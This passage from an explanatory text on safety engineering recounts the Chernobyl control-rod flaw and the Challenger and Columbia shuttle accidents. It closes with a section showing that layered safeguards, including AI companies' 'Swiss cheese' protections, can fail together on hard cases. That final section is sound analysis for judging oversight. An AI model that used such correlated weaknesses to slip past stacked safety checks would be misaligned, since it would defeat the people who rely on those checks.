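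The theory is easier to test if people apply it before anything goes wrong. A Lund University (2026) programme lists a talk by Sara Lind on using the model to assess organisational change. If an assessor recorded which organisations had moved closest to their limits, researchers could later check whether those organisations went on to have more accidents.

### Making the limits visible

Rasmussen considers three ways to counter migration. Engineers can add more margin, but people will probably adapt and use it up. Safety then depends on how well they can recover after going too far, and a redesign that makes the loss of control more abrupt may leave them worse off. Managers can run safety campaigns, but these work only while they keep counteracting the pressure of daily work. He prefers to identify the limits of safe operation, make them visible to the people doing the work, and let those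 people practise near them. He thinks working close to a known limit may be both safer and more efficient than keeping a large margin that erodes unpredictably.

Rasmussen and Svedung (2000), in *Proactive Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*, develop this into a control loop. An organisation states how safe it intends to be, measures how safe it is, and corrects the difference without waiting for an accident. On a building site, it can measure safety by counting the common injuries. A nuclear plant has too few accidents for counting to help, so designers calculate its risk in advance. Rasmussen wants the designers to write down the assumptions behind the calculation and the operators to treat these as limits. If the calculation assumes that technicians test a pump every month, for example, someone should keep checking that they do. This is close to Rushby's proposal to monitor the assumptions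 in a contract while a system runs. In 1997 Rasmussen thought such analysis was possible for tightly structured plants, but still a research problem for less structured work.

A light on the Herald's bridge would have made one limit visible, but it would not have shown the captain how much stability the added equipment and excess loads had already used up. One person's safe limit depends on what others have done, so a full display would have needed information from the shipyard, the truck companies and the passenger office.

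Alaska Airlines had an explicit limit, which allowed up to 0.040 inches of looseness between the screw and the nut. In 1997, mechanics measured exactly 0.040 inches on the aircraft that later crashed. Dekker describes how the airline released it six days later without replacing any parts, after a second check gave a better reading. The mechanics had used the airline's only fixture for the job, a home-made one that did not meet the manufacturer's specifications, and their readings often varied widely. Nobody required them to record the measurements over time, so they did not know how fast the part was approaching the limit.

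## Chernobyl: a shutdown system that increased power

At Three Mile Island, operators turned down a safety system that they should have left running. At Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button early on 26 April 1986, and within seconds a power surge destroyed the reactor. The most widely accepted explanation is in *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) usually called INSAG-7 after the agency's nuclear safety advisory group. The IAEA published it with two Soviet investigations from 1991, one of them by a commission set up by the state regulator and chaired by N. A. Shteynberg.

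Engineers often treat stopping as the safe response to trouble, but whether stopping this reactor was safe depended on the state it was in.

### Steam, xenon and graphite

In a reactor, each atom that splits releases neutrons, which can split more atoms. Control rods absorb neutrons, so lowering them into the core normally reduces the power. Slow neutrons split uranium more readily than fast ones. In most water-cooled reactors, the water slows the neutrons, so the reaction weakens if the water boils away. Chernobyl's RBMK reactors used graphite to slow the neutrons, and the cooling water mainly absorbed them. When some of the water turned to steam, it absorbed fewer neutrons and the power tended to rise, which produced more steam.

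This effect changed as the reactor aged. A new RBMK contained about 240 extra absorbers, and with these in place, steam slightly weakened the reaction. Staff removed them as the fuel burned up, and Unit 4 had one left in April 1986. Engineers express such effects in a unit called β, the fraction of neutrons that appear after a short delay. Above 1β, the reaction can grow without waiting for those neutrons, and the power can multiply within a second. At Chernobyl's Unit 1, the measured effect of steam went from −0.16β with 215 extra absorbers to +4.9β with 39. Testing the reactor when it was new would therefore not have shown that steam would later strengthen the reaction.

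Xenon, a by-product of the reaction, also absorbs neutrons. It builds up for some hours after power falls, so operators have to withdraw control rods to keep the reaction going. The operating reactivity margin measured how much absorbing capacity the rods still had in the core, in units of standard rods. At a margin of 15, pulling every rod out would have strengthened the reaction as much as pulling out 15 standard ones. Below 26, the staff needed the chief engineer's permission to continue, and at 15 they had to shut the reactor down.

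The computer that calculated the margin stood about 50 metres from the control console and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a result. Operators thought the limit on the margin was meant to help them spread power evenly through a very large core. An operator confirms this in the trade journal NEI Magazine and adds that the limits date from a 1975 accident at the Leningrad plant. Nobody had told the operators that the margin also determined whether the emergency shutdown would work.

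The shutdown system could increase power because of the shape of its control rods. Most rods had a length of graphite below the absorbing part, which kept water out of the channel when the rod was up. With a rod fully withdrawn, the graphite sat in the middle of the 7-metre-high core, with 1.25 metres of water above and below it. When the rod started down, the absorber entered at the top while the graphite pushed the water out at the bottom. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction slowed at the top and sped up at the bottom. The rods moved at 0.4 metres a second, so they took about three seconds to push the water out and 18 seconds to go all the way in.

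Which effect was larger depended on where the neutrons were. Chan and Dastur (1989), in *The Sensitivity of Positive Scram Reactivity to Neutronic Decoupling in the RBMK-1000*, calculated that the rods would at first strengthen the reaction if it was concentrated near the top and bottom of the core, and weaken it if it was concentrated in the middle. The number of withdrawn rods also mattered. According to calculations the Shteynberg commission cites, a shutdown with a margin of about 30 rods greatly weakened the reaction. With 15 rods, it removed less than 1β of reactivity in the first six seconds, and with seven, it strengthened the reaction for the first eight seconds.

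### The night of 25 to 26 April

The test that led to the accident was meant to improve safety. The designers planned to use the turbine, which keeps spinning for a while after its steam is cut off, to power the pumps if the plant lost its outside electricity supply. Unit 4 had gone into service in December 1983 without anyone testing the plan. Tests on Unit 3 in 1982 had shown that the current did not last long enough, and engineers had tried again with improved equipment in 1984 and 1985.

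Operators began reducing power at 01:06 on 25 April, with a margin of 31 rods. By about 04:00 the reactor was at half power and xenon was building up. At 07:10 the computer gave a margin of 13.2 rods, which required an immediate shutdown. The staff had noted in the log that the program was leaving out 12 rods, and they kept the reactor running. At 14:00 they disconnected the emergency cooling system, as the test plan required. The controller of the Kiev power grid then asked them to postpone the test, and the reactor ran at half power for nine more hours without emergency cooling.

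The operators resumed the power reduction at 23:10. At 00:28, while they were switching from one automatic control system to another, the power fell from about 500 megawatts of heat to 30. Full power was 3,200. The investigators never established why it fell. Xenon was now building up quickly, and the operators had to withdraw more rods to bring the power back. By about one o'clock they had reached 200 megawatts and could get no higher. The test plan called for 700, but they decided to go ahead with the test.

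They had also disabled the automatic shutdown that would follow if both turbines stopped, and had left the trip for low water in the steam drums at its less strict setting. They then switched on the last two of the eight main pumps. The high flow and low power left the core full of water only about 3°C below boiling, so a small rise in power could produce a lot of steam. At 01:22:30 the plant's computer recorded the reactor's state on tape. Engineers at another plant later calculated from this tape that the margin had been about eight rods, which nobody in the control room knew at the time.

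At 01:23:04 the operators cut off the steam to the turbine. Four of the pumps slowed with the turbine, and over the next 35 seconds the flow of water fell by 10 to 15 per cent. The commission found no sign of rising power in those 35 seconds. At 01:23:40 the operator pressed the shutdown button, for reasons the commission could not establish. Three seconds later, alarms signalled that the power was too high and rising too fast. Six seconds after that, another alarm indicated that a fuel channel had burst. The structure around the core could withstand two channels bursting at once, but not many more. According to the commission's reconstruction, the steam shifted the structure above the core and jammed the rods about halfway down. The operating log for 01:24 records "severe shocks".

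### What made the shutdown dangerous

Several conditions had to coincide for the shutdown system to increase power. Nearly all the rods were at the top, so there was water beneath them for the graphite to push out. Xenon had weakened the reaction in the middle of the core, so the upper and lower halves behaved almost like separate reactors, and the falling rods could speed up the lower one before the absorbers reached it. The water there was about to boil, and boiling would add more power because the fuel was old and the extra absorbers were gone. According to the same calculations, pressing the button with a margin of 30 rods would have shut the reactor down.

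The commission thinks that from about half past midnight, using the emergency shutdown would have damaged the core, though it wanted further studies to confirm this. If it is right, the operators had lost their main protection almost an hour before they used it. The rule about the margin could no longer help them, because it required a shutdown at 15 rods, which was reasonable at that level but dangerous once the margin had fallen to eight. Returning absorbers to the core gradually would have been safer, but the operators could have chosen to do this only if they had known that the emergency shutdown was dangerous.

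The reactor could also have reached a similar state without anyone breaking a rule. The commission describes a reactor running at full power, with a permitted margin of 26 rods, when a fault causes the automatic controls to cut the power to 200 or 300 megawatts. About an hour later, xenon could have reduced the margin below 15 rods, and any attempt to shut down the reactor could then have caused the same accident.

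In Leveson's terms, the control structure delivered the command, and the rods moved as designed. The operators misunderstood what the command would do, and so, apparently, did the people who wrote their instructions.

Investigators still disagreed in 1991 about whether the rods alone started the surge. Three Soviet computer models all showed the reaction shifting to the bottom of the core and growing after the button was pressed, but their estimates of the peak ranged from 3.5 to about 80 times the initial power. None reproduced the alarms that came three seconds after the button was pressed. One design institute therefore argued that something else must have contributed, such as a disturbance in the pumps. The advisory group thought the rods had probably been decisive, but questioned whether the answer mattered, since any of several weaknesses could have destroyed the reactor. The answer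 doesn't matter for judging the shutdown system, because a shutdown that can add power in a state the reactor can reach is a hazard even if something else started this surge.

### From INSAG-1 to INSAG-7

The IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-1, 1986), the group's first report, relied on what Soviet experts said at a meeting in Vienna four months after the accident. The experts blamed an "extremely improbable combination" of violations by the staff and did not mention the effect of the rods. Six years later, the group re-examined the main accusations against the staff.

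| What the operators did | INSAG-1 | INSAG-7 |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the reactor below 700 megawatts | Rules forbade it | No rule forbade it, but one should have |
| Disconnected the emergency cooling | A violation | Permissible with the chief engineer's approval, which they had; no effect on the accident |
| Disabled the shutdown for a stop of both turbines | This shutdown would have saved the reactor | Procedures required disabling it at low power; the shutdown might have destroyed the reactor sooner |
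| Ran with too small a margin | A violation | A violation, and far more dangerous than the group had realised |

The third row shows how the group's view of an earlier shutdown changed once it learned that the rods could increase power. In 1986 it assumed that an earlier shutdown would have prevented the accident. It later concluded that the disabled protection, had it been active, would probably have caused the same surge 36 seconds earlier.

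Analysts outside the Soviet Union seem to have found the explanation when their calculations showed that steam alone could not produce a surge as sharp as the one reported in Vienna. They looked for another source of power and identified the rods. Soviet experts acknowledged the effect publicly in 1987, but V. P. Volkov of the Kurchatov Institute, the reactor's scientific manager, had blamed the core and the rods in a letter to his director within a week of the accident. The director chaired two official meetings in June 1986 that attributed the accident entirely to the staff.

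The group still severely criticised the operators for changing the test on the spot when the plant was in a very different state from the one planned. It also pointed out that with nearly every rod fully withdrawn, even well-designed rods would have been slow to take effect. Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's former deputy chief engineer, thought the correction did not go far enough. *Why INSAG has still got it wrong* (Dyatlov, 1995) objects, among other things, to the theory that the high flow of water made the core unstable. Dyatlov had an obvious interest in blaming the design, but the Shteynberg commission also thought that running all eight pumps had, if anything, held the surge back.

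### The warning from Ignalina

Engineers had measured the effect of the rods more than two years earlier. In late 1983, while starting up the first reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania, they found that the reaction briefly strengthened when rods moved down from their highest position. They saw the same effect during the start-up of Chernobyl's Unit 4, where it was slightly smaller, according to a letter translated on the website Forgotten Chernobyl. These were calibration runs with some of the rods, and the measured effects were small, which may have made the problem easier to put aside.

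The Kurchatov Institute warned in December 1983 that a shutdown after a drop to half power might strengthen the reaction, and thought that closer study would probably "reveal other dangerous situations". The start-up teams proposed redesigning the rods and, until that was done, limiting how many could be fully withdrawn. In 1984 the chief designer told every RBMK plant that he intended to impose such a limit, which would allow up to 150 rods to be fully withdrawn and require the rest to be at least half a metre into the core.

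He never imposed the proposed limit. INSAG-7 reports a widespread belief that the dangerous conditions would not occur. The limit was also poorly worked out, since by the commission's estimate it would have allowed a margin of only three to five rods, when the existing minimum was 15.

### Migration or a defective design?

Rasmussen attributes Chernobyl, like Zeebrugge, to migration under pressure to cut costs "in an aggressive, competitive environment". That description does not fit Chernobyl, a Soviet power station that belonged to the state, had no competitors and could not go bankrupt.

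It did have production targets. The Shteynberg commission says that bonuses and penalties encouraged staff to put planned output before safety, and that a habit of reaching the set goal at all costs played a part that night. The designers were under economic pressure too. They accepted a strong steam effect to get more energy from each load of fuel, and they built the protection system to reduce power gradually in most emergencies because the grid depended heavily on these plants. Rasmussen's claim becomes plausible if "competitive" is replaced by "under pressure to produce".

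There is less evidence of gradual drift. The 1965 draft of the reactor had 212 rods with absorbers 7 metres long, 68 of them reserved for emergencies. The first reactors had 179 rods, mostly with 5-metre absorbers, and only 21 for emergencies. Unit 4 had 211 rods of the same design and 24 for emergencies. These changes appear to have reduced the safety margin, but the commission does not say why the designers made them. Operators at Leningrad had also run with a margin well below 15 before their accident in 1975, but two cases at different plants more than ten years apart do not establish a trend. There is no record here like the airline's, which shows lubrication intervals growing steadily longer. The rods were also dangerous from the day Unit 4 started, so that hazard did not depend on drift.

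The other reading is that the reactor had a defective part, which a competent analysis would have exposed. The advisory group says that independent review would "surely" have found the defects, and people had in fact found them before the accident. The design also broke existing Soviet rules. One required the emergency button to stop the reaction quickly and reliably. Another required designers to avoid a reactor in which rising power strengthened the reaction, or to prove that it was safe. The designers did neither, and their safety report did not list the violations. Checking the design against the written requirements would have caught the problem, unlike in the software accidents Leveson describes.

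An engineer who examined a rod alone would have found nothing wrong. The absorber absorbed neutrons and the graphite kept out water, as the designers intended. The danger appeared only in a core with a particular distribution of neutrons. The designers had no calculations or measurements of the steam effect below half power, and suitable three-dimensional models became available only shortly before the accident. A proper analysis of the rod would therefore have had to include most of the reactor. Such an analysis could not have predicted the size of the surge, but the measurements at Ignalina were enough to justify new rods.

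The defective design explains why the shutdown button increased power, and production pressure helps to explain why the staff continued a test that was going badly. Neither fully explains why a fault the designers knew about in 1983 was still there in 1986, or why the operators had not heard of it. That was a failure to act on a warning and pass it on, much like the one at Babcock & Wilcox before Three Mile Island. The commission adds that no single organisation in the Soviet Union was responsible for the safety of a nuclear plant as a whole.

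Less than a month and a half after the accident, the authorities announced the main technical changes. The commission takes this speed as a sign that the designers had already known what was needed. Engineers put 80 to 90 absorbers back into each core, doubled the minimum margin to 30 rods, and gave operators a display showing the margin. They also installed a separate set of emergency rods that take effect in under 2.5 seconds, and replaced the old rods with ones that leave no water beneath them. With the new rods, the margin became much closer to what the operators had always thought it was, a guide to keeping the power evenly spread.

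## Challenger and Columbia: known defects accepted as normal

Chernobyl's designers had known about the effect of the control rods for more than two years before the accident. NASA and its contractor Morton Thiokol had more than eight years of warnings about the joint that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986. Insulating foam had been coming off shuttles since the first flights when it caused the loss of Columbia on 1 February 2003. Seven astronauts died in each shuttle accident.

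A shuttle's crew rode in a winged orbiter attached to a large external tank of liquid hydrogen and oxygen. Two solid-fuel boosters on the sides of the tank supplied most of the thrust for the first two minutes of flight.

### The booster joint

Technicians at the launch site stacked each booster from steel segments. The rim of one segment fitted into a slot in the next. Two rubber O-rings, each about 7 millimetres thick, ran round the joint to keep the burning gas in, and putty shielded them from the heat. At ignition, gas pressure was meant to push on the putty, compress the air behind it, and force the first ring into the gap between the metal surfaces. If the first ring leaked, the second was supposed to seal the joint in the same way.

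The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) explains why this did not work. Thiokol had calculated that pressure would close the gap in the booster joint, but a 1977 test showed that it bent the two pieces of metal apart. The gap started to widen at ignition and was fully open about 0.6 seconds later, so the O-rings had to seal in about the first fifth of a second or spring outwards fast enough to follow the metal. The movement could leave the second ring not touching the metal.

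Cold rubber springs back slowly. In 1985 Thiokol squeezed O-rings between metal plates, then moved the plates apart about as fast as the joint opens. At 100°F (38°C) the ring kept touching the metal. At 75°F (24°C) it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F (10°C) it still had not regained contact when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes.

A tight fit also made the ring less likely to seal. On Challenger, the average gap before ignition was about a tenth of a millimetre, which pressed the ring against all three walls of its groove and left no room for gas to get behind it and push. The Rogers Commission reports that in small-scale tests at 25°F (−4°C), rings in a gap this narrow did not seal, while rings in a gap five times wider usually did. Cold putty could also hold back the gas until the joint had opened.

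The second ring was made of the same rubber as the first and sat in the same moving joint, so a cold morning could make both fail. This would be a common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail for the same reason.

### Eight years of warnings

Each time the joint behaved worse than expected, NASA and Thiokol found a reason to continue. The nozzle joint in the table is a similar one at the bottom of the booster.

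| | What tests and flights revealed | What NASA and Thiokol did |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | The joint opens under pressure | An engineer at NASA's Marshall centre called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable"; Thiokol saw no serious problem |
| November 1981 | Hot gas burned 1.3 mm into a first ring | Managers left it out of the top-level review for the next flight |
| 1982 | The second ring might not seal once the joint had opened | Marshall rated the joint as having no backup; NASA then waived the rule that required one |
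| February 1984 | Gas burned two more first rings | NASA accepted some burning, since it expected at most 2.3 mm and a ring had sealed in the laboratory with 2.4 mm missing |
| January 1985 | After a launch at 53°F (12°C), soot got past first rings | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but … acceptable" |
| April 1985 | A first ring in a nozzle joint never sealed and lost 4.3 mm; the second ring also burned | Marshall imposed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it six times in a row |

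The 1982 decision changed the joint's official redundancy rating. NASA rated a part "Criticality 1R" if it had a backup and the failure of both could kill the crew, and "Criticality 1" if it had no backup. In 1980 NASA rated the joint 1R, although it noted in the same entry that nobody could verify the second ring as a backup once the pressure passed about 40 per cent of its maximum. Marshall changed the rating to Criticality 1 in December 1982. NASA approved the waiver in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch.

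Many people still believed the second ring would work as a backup. Glynn Lunney, a former shuttle programme manager who had handled the waiver, testified that he had expected two working seals most of the time. Thiokol and Marshall kept writing 1R in their problem reports, and the Rogers Commission found the old rating still in Marshall's tracking system five weeks after the accident. In Leveson's terms, the managers' process models were still wrong after NASA had corrected the record.

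One of the checks on the joint probably damaged it. Technicians looked for leaks by pumping air into the space between the two rings. Putty could hide a leak in the first ring, so they raised the test pressure, in steps, to four times its original level. But the stronger test blew holes in the putty, and at ignition these holes let jets of hot gas reach the ring. Nozzle-joint rings showed burning or leakage on 12 per cent of flights at the lowest test pressure and 88 per cent at the highest. NASA had also changed the putty and reused more casings in those years, so the test may not explain the whole increase. Witnesses from both organisations said they had known the test made holes. They kept using it because they wanted to be sure the first ring could seal.

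### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time the next morning. Thiokol's engineers in Utah were alarmed and arranged a conference call with NASA managers at Marshall and at the launch site. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, recommended waiting until the O-rings were at least 53°F, the lowest temperature of any earlier launch.

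Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected that no rule set a minimum temperature for the joint and that Thiokol was proposing one on the eve of a launch. Someone pointed out that soot had also got past a first ring on a flight at 75°F. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, replied that the cold flight had left much more soot and that it was blacker, but he could not quantify the danger. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

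Thiokol's staff left the line for about half an hour. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior vice-president then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol came back on the line and recommended a launch. When a Marshall manager asked whether anyone disagreed, nobody spoke.

Lund later told the Rogers Commission that Thiokol was used to proving to Marshall that a booster was ready. That evening his team had tried to prove that the booster would fail, and "we were unable to do that". Marshall did not report Thiokol's objection to the senior officials who could have stopped the launch. The launch director testified that he would not have launched if he had known about it.

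By morning the joint that failed was at about 28°F (−2°C). Cameras recorded smoke coming from it less than a second after ignition, and a flame at about 58 seconds. The leak weakened or burned through the external tank, and the shuttle broke up.

The managers had compared temperatures only among flights with damaged rings, which showed no obvious pattern between 53 and 75°F. They left out the flights with no damage. Of the 20 flights at 66°F or warmer, three had damage, while all four flights at 63°F or colder did. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would be about 1 in 300. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the line between warm and cold was drawn after the results were known. The records also contained no flight nearly as cold as the one planned. That was a reason to wait, and the wait could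 have been short, since Thiokol had at first suggested launching around noon or in the afternoon.

### Feynman's two estimates

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman collected estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew on one flight. They ranged from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from managers. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

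The engineers disagreed about how likely the main engines were to fail. Those at the manufacturer estimated 1 in 10,000, those at Marshall 1 in 300, and an outside consultant 1 or 2 in 100. NASA's managers again put it at 1 in 100,000. The record of solid rockets gave little support to the low estimates, since 121 of nearly 2,900 had failed. Feynman thought careful selection and inspection could at best bring the failure rate a little below 1 in 100. NASA replied that crewed flights were different and that their probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68, before retiring the fleet in 2011.

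Feynman also objected to how managers calculated safety margins. The deepest burn they were considering went a third of the way through the ring's radius, and in a test a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so they claimed "a safety factor of three". He compared this with a bridge that develops a crack a third of the way through a beam. The designers never intended the beam to crack, so the crack shows that they misunderstood something, and nobody can predict how deep the next one will go.

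He found a similar decline in standards for the main engines, where turbine blades kept cracking. Under American aviation rules, a cracked blade is a failure, but NASA came to count only a broken one, on the theory that cracks grow slowly and inspectors can replace a cracked blade between flights. In his words, this made the cracks "merely a maintenance problem". He accepted that the theory might be right, but did not think anyone had shown that it was.

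### Columbia and the foam

Foam kept the fuel in the external tank cold. About 82 seconds into Columbia's last launch, a piece up to 27 inches (69 cm) long broke off near the struts that held the orbiter's nose to the tank. The foam was so light that the air slowed it almost at once, and the orbiter ran into it at more than 400 miles an hour (640 km/h), according to a NASA case study (2011). The foam made a hole in the heat-resistant panels on the front edge of the left wing. When Columbia re-entered the atmosphere sixteen days later, hot gas entered through the hole and destroyed the wing.

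The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported in August 2003, tested one of these panels by firing foam at it. The foam made a hole about 40 centimetres across. Many people at NASA had not believed that something so light could break the panel.

NASA's requirements did not allow the tank to shed debris that could damage the orbiter, and the orbiter's heat shield was not designed to withstand such impacts. Yet the board found that foam had come off on more than 80 per cent of the flights with usable pictures. The foam ramp that shed the piece that fatally damaged Columbia had lost foam on at least six earlier flights. After each landing, technicians counted the damaged heat-shield tiles and repaired them. Because the orbiters kept coming back in a repairable state, managers began to treat foam strikes as a maintenance matter rather than a breach of a safety requirement, a pattern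 Feynman had described with the turbine blades.

In October 2002, foam from the same ramp dented one of Atlantis's boosters. Managers had formally classed earlier foam losses there as anomalies, but not this one. Instead, they asked for a study and let its deadline slip until after the next two launches, the second of which was Columbia's.

Analysts saw the strike on film the day after Columbia's launch, but the film did not show what it had done to the wing. The leader of the photographic group asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager with experience of military imaging, about getting pictures of the wing in orbit, and Hale agreed to look into it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted three separate requests for images and at least eight other "missed opportunities" to discover the damage. The head of the mission management team ended the effort when she could not find anyone who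 had formally established that the pictures were required. The engineers assessing the damage could hardly establish the need without seeing the wing. As the board observed, they had to prove the situation was unsafe, much as Lund had felt he had to in 1986.

While Columbia was in orbit, engineers relied on a computer model calibrated with debris hundreds of times smaller than the piece that hit the wing. The model predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the tiles, but the engineers discounted this because it usually overestimated damage. Some managers also thought that nothing could be done for the crew even if the wing had a hole in it. After the accident, a NASA study for the investigation board found that a rescue by Atlantis would have been difficult but might have been feasible if managers had recognised the damage in the first week.

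### Did the managers know?

The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying the Challenger records. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she explained the decision to launch as the result of the "normalization of deviance", a process in which each step looks small and follows the rules. Engineers see something the design did not predict, such as a burned O-ring. They investigate, find a plausible cause, and calculate that some safety margin remains. A formal review accepts their argument, and the shuttle flies safely. Burned rings are then considered expected, so people compare the next one with the last one instead of with the original design, which allowed no burning.

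Vaughan's account resembles Rasmussen's migration, but she explains how the people involved could see the evidence, discuss it openly, and still not recognise how far they had moved. She emphasises that working engineers made many of the early decisions to accept the damage, and she rejects the idea that managers calculated the risk and broke the rules to keep to the schedule. Engineers and managers had come to share the belief that the joint was an acceptable risk, and NASA's divisions and paperwork kept outsiders from questioning it.

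The rival view is that the managers knew enough to see that the risk was unreasonable and took it anyway. The Rogers Commission comes close to this when it finds that Thiokol's management reversed its recommendation at Marshall's urging, against its engineers' views, "in order to accommodate a major customer". *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall centre, says the commission's view was that managers "had known (or should have known)" that the joints were hazardous. The words in brackets matter because managers who did not know of the hazard may have been sincere but careless, rather than reckless.

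Vaughan explains the years before the Challenger accident better than her critics do. It is hard to believe that dozens of engineers and managers at two organisations knowingly gambled with astronauts' lives on flight after flight, when losing a shuttle would also have been disastrous for their careers and employers. They also wrote down their reasons, many of which were flawed in ways that people acting in bad faith would probably have hidden.

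Her account is less convincing about the night before the launch. By then the people who knew the joint best no longer accepted the deviation as normal, and they said so. Mulloy had some grounds for doubting the 53-degree limit, which came from one earlier flight rather than from a known point of failure, but the forecast was far below that limit. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, told him that the motor had not been qualified even down to 40°F (4°C). Mulloy answered that this figure referred to the average temperature of the fuel, which was still warm enough. But warm fuel did not show that a seal near the outside of the booster would work below freezing. Mulloy may have been sincere, but a manager responsible for seven lives should have asked for better evidence, or at least taken the dispute to his superiors.

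A foam strike fits Vaughan's account better, because far fewer people thought in advance that it was likely to kill the crew. The board adopted much of her explanation, but she worked with the board and helped write the chapter comparing the two accidents, so its agreement is not independent confirmation.

### NASA's safety organisation

The commission was surprised that no witness mentioned NASA's safety staff in many hours of testimony. Nobody had invited them to the telephone conference. The chief engineer at headquarters had overall responsibility for safety, but one person on the staff spent a quarter of his time on the shuttle's reliability, maintenance and quality, and another spent a tenth. At the Marshall and Kennedy centres, safety offices reported to the managers whose work they were supposed to check. NASA had declared the shuttle "operational" after the first four flights, and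 cut safety staff while the number of flights increased.

The staff who remained did little or no analysis of trends in the O-ring damage. Wiley Bunn, Marshall's director of reliability and quality assurance, said that the data, when put together properly, "just jumps off the page at you". From 1983, project offices also no longer had to report most safety problems to the next level of management. The official who proposed this change later said he had been trying to streamline the system.

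After Challenger, NASA redesigned the joint, added a third O-ring and heaters, and set up a new safety office at headquarters. No booster joint destroyed another shuttle. But the Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that the causes of the institutional failure behind Challenger "have not been fixed". Safety offices still depended on the shuttle programme for much of their money. This time safety staff attended the meetings where managers discussed the foam, but they raised no strong objection. The board also found more than 3,000 waivers in force for critical parts, so many that people probably no longer saw a waiver as a warning. It listed "reliance on past success as a substitute for sound engineering practices" among the causes. Feynman had made nearly the same complaint seventeen years earlier.

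After Columbia, Leveson and colleagues at MIT looked for weaknesses in the control structure of NASA's safety organisation. They argued that giving safety staff more independence would not be enough. NASA had grouped system safety with reliability and quality assurance, whose staff mostly check whether finished hardware meets its requirements. By then it is expensive to change a design, and the designers have often stopped listening. Leveson proposed putting safety engineers in the design teams from the start and giving a separate body, outside the programme's budget and schedule, the power to refuse waivers. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also recommended an independent technical authority with control over waivers.

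Her group modelled how such an authority might fare over time and found that it could lose influence because of its own success. In the model, years without an accident make managers confident, so they spend less on safety, and good engineers move to other jobs. NASA had already gone through something similar between the Apollo programme and 1986.

### What the parts were supposed to guarantee

The Rogers Commission found no flight hardware outside the shuttle's design specifications, but engineers had known since 1977 that the booster joint moved in the opposite direction from the one its designers had assumed. Tests of the joint and inspections of recovered boosters had both revealed the hazard. Unlike the Polar Lander, Challenger is therefore poor evidence that a system of flawless parts can be unsafe. It shows much better that a correct test result does not protect anyone if the people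 who receive it can keep changing what counts as a pass.

Columbia's tank and orbiter were linked by something like an assume-guarantee contract. The orbiter's heat shield would protect the crew if nothing hit it hard, and the tank was supposed to shed nothing that could. Unlike the requirement for a free data bus in the braking example, NASA had written this condition down, but flight after flight violated it. The original argument for the heat shield then no longer applied, and engineers needed either a tank that kept its foam or a shield that could withstand the impact. Instead, they relied on the fact that orbiters had survived earlier flights.

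The shuttle's main engines gave Feynman a reason to favour testing components. Aircraft engine makers usually start with materials, then move to parts such as bearings and blades, and assemble the whole engine last, so they find most faults while these are still cheap to fix. NASA designed and assembled the shuttle's engine all at once, and then had to use complete engines to find out why blades cracked. Feynman called this "top-down" design and objected to its order of building and testing. This is a different matter from Leveson's advice to begin a hazard analysis with the whole system.

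Feynman admired the shuttle's flight software more than any other part. Programmers checked each new line of code, then each module, then the complete system. A separate group then looked for faults as a suspicious customer would. Managers had recently suggested cutting these tests because the software had a good record. Feynman urged them not to, since even a small change to one program can affect another in ways the programmer does not expect.

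## Why several layers of protection can fail together

If two safeguards each miss 10 per cent of dangerous cases and their failures are independent, only 1 per cent of those cases get past both. Ten such safeguards would let through one case in ten billion. AI companies also argue that their systems are safer because they have several layers of protection, often without giving figures. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the company's safeguards for robots to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and an accident happens only when the holes in all the slices line up.

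Multiplying two safeguards' miss rates gives the rate at which both miss only if the second works as well on the cases the first missed as on the rest. Challenger's two O-rings did not meet this condition because the cold that morning stiffened both.

### Easy cases and hard cases

A case that is hard for one safeguard is often hard for the next. Let t be the chance that a safeguard misses a particular case. Suppose two safeguards have the same t on every case, and that for any given case, chance decides separately whether each one fails. Both then miss that case with probability t × t, or t². The joint rate over all cases is the average of t²:

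joint miss rate = mean of t² = (mean of t)² + variance of t

The usual calculation includes only the first term and omits the variance, which measures how much t differs from case to case. The variance is zero if all cases are equally hard. Otherwise it is positive, and leaving it out makes the pair look safer than it is.

Suppose 90 per cent of cases are easy, with t = 0.01, and 10 per cent are hard, with t = 0.91. Out of 1,000 cases, the first safeguard misses 9 easy ones and 91 hard ones, which is still 10 per cent. The second catches nearly all of those 9 but only about 8 of the 91. About 83 cases get past both, so the joint rate is about 8.3 per cent instead of 1 per cent. The formula gives the same result, since the squared mean (0.01) plus the variance (0.0729) is 0.0829.

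Further layers of the same kind help very little. A third lowers the joint failure rate to about 7.5 per cent, and with ten layers it is still almost 4 per cent.

Conditions at the time can also make a case hard. In Rasmussen's account of how safety margins erode, one shortage of money weakens several safeguards over the same years, which raises t for all of them.

Testing either safeguard alone would show a miss rate of 10 per cent whether or not there were any hard cases. To find the joint rate, testers have to run both safeguards on the same cases and count how many get past both. With 1,000 dangerous cases, they could easily tell 83 joint misses from 10. But if each safeguard missed one case in 100,000 and they failed independently, both would miss the same case once in ten billion, and nobody can run enough tests to check that rate. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental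 Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, reach this conclusion about separately written programs and add that the other arguments for independence are too weak to justify taking it as an axiom.

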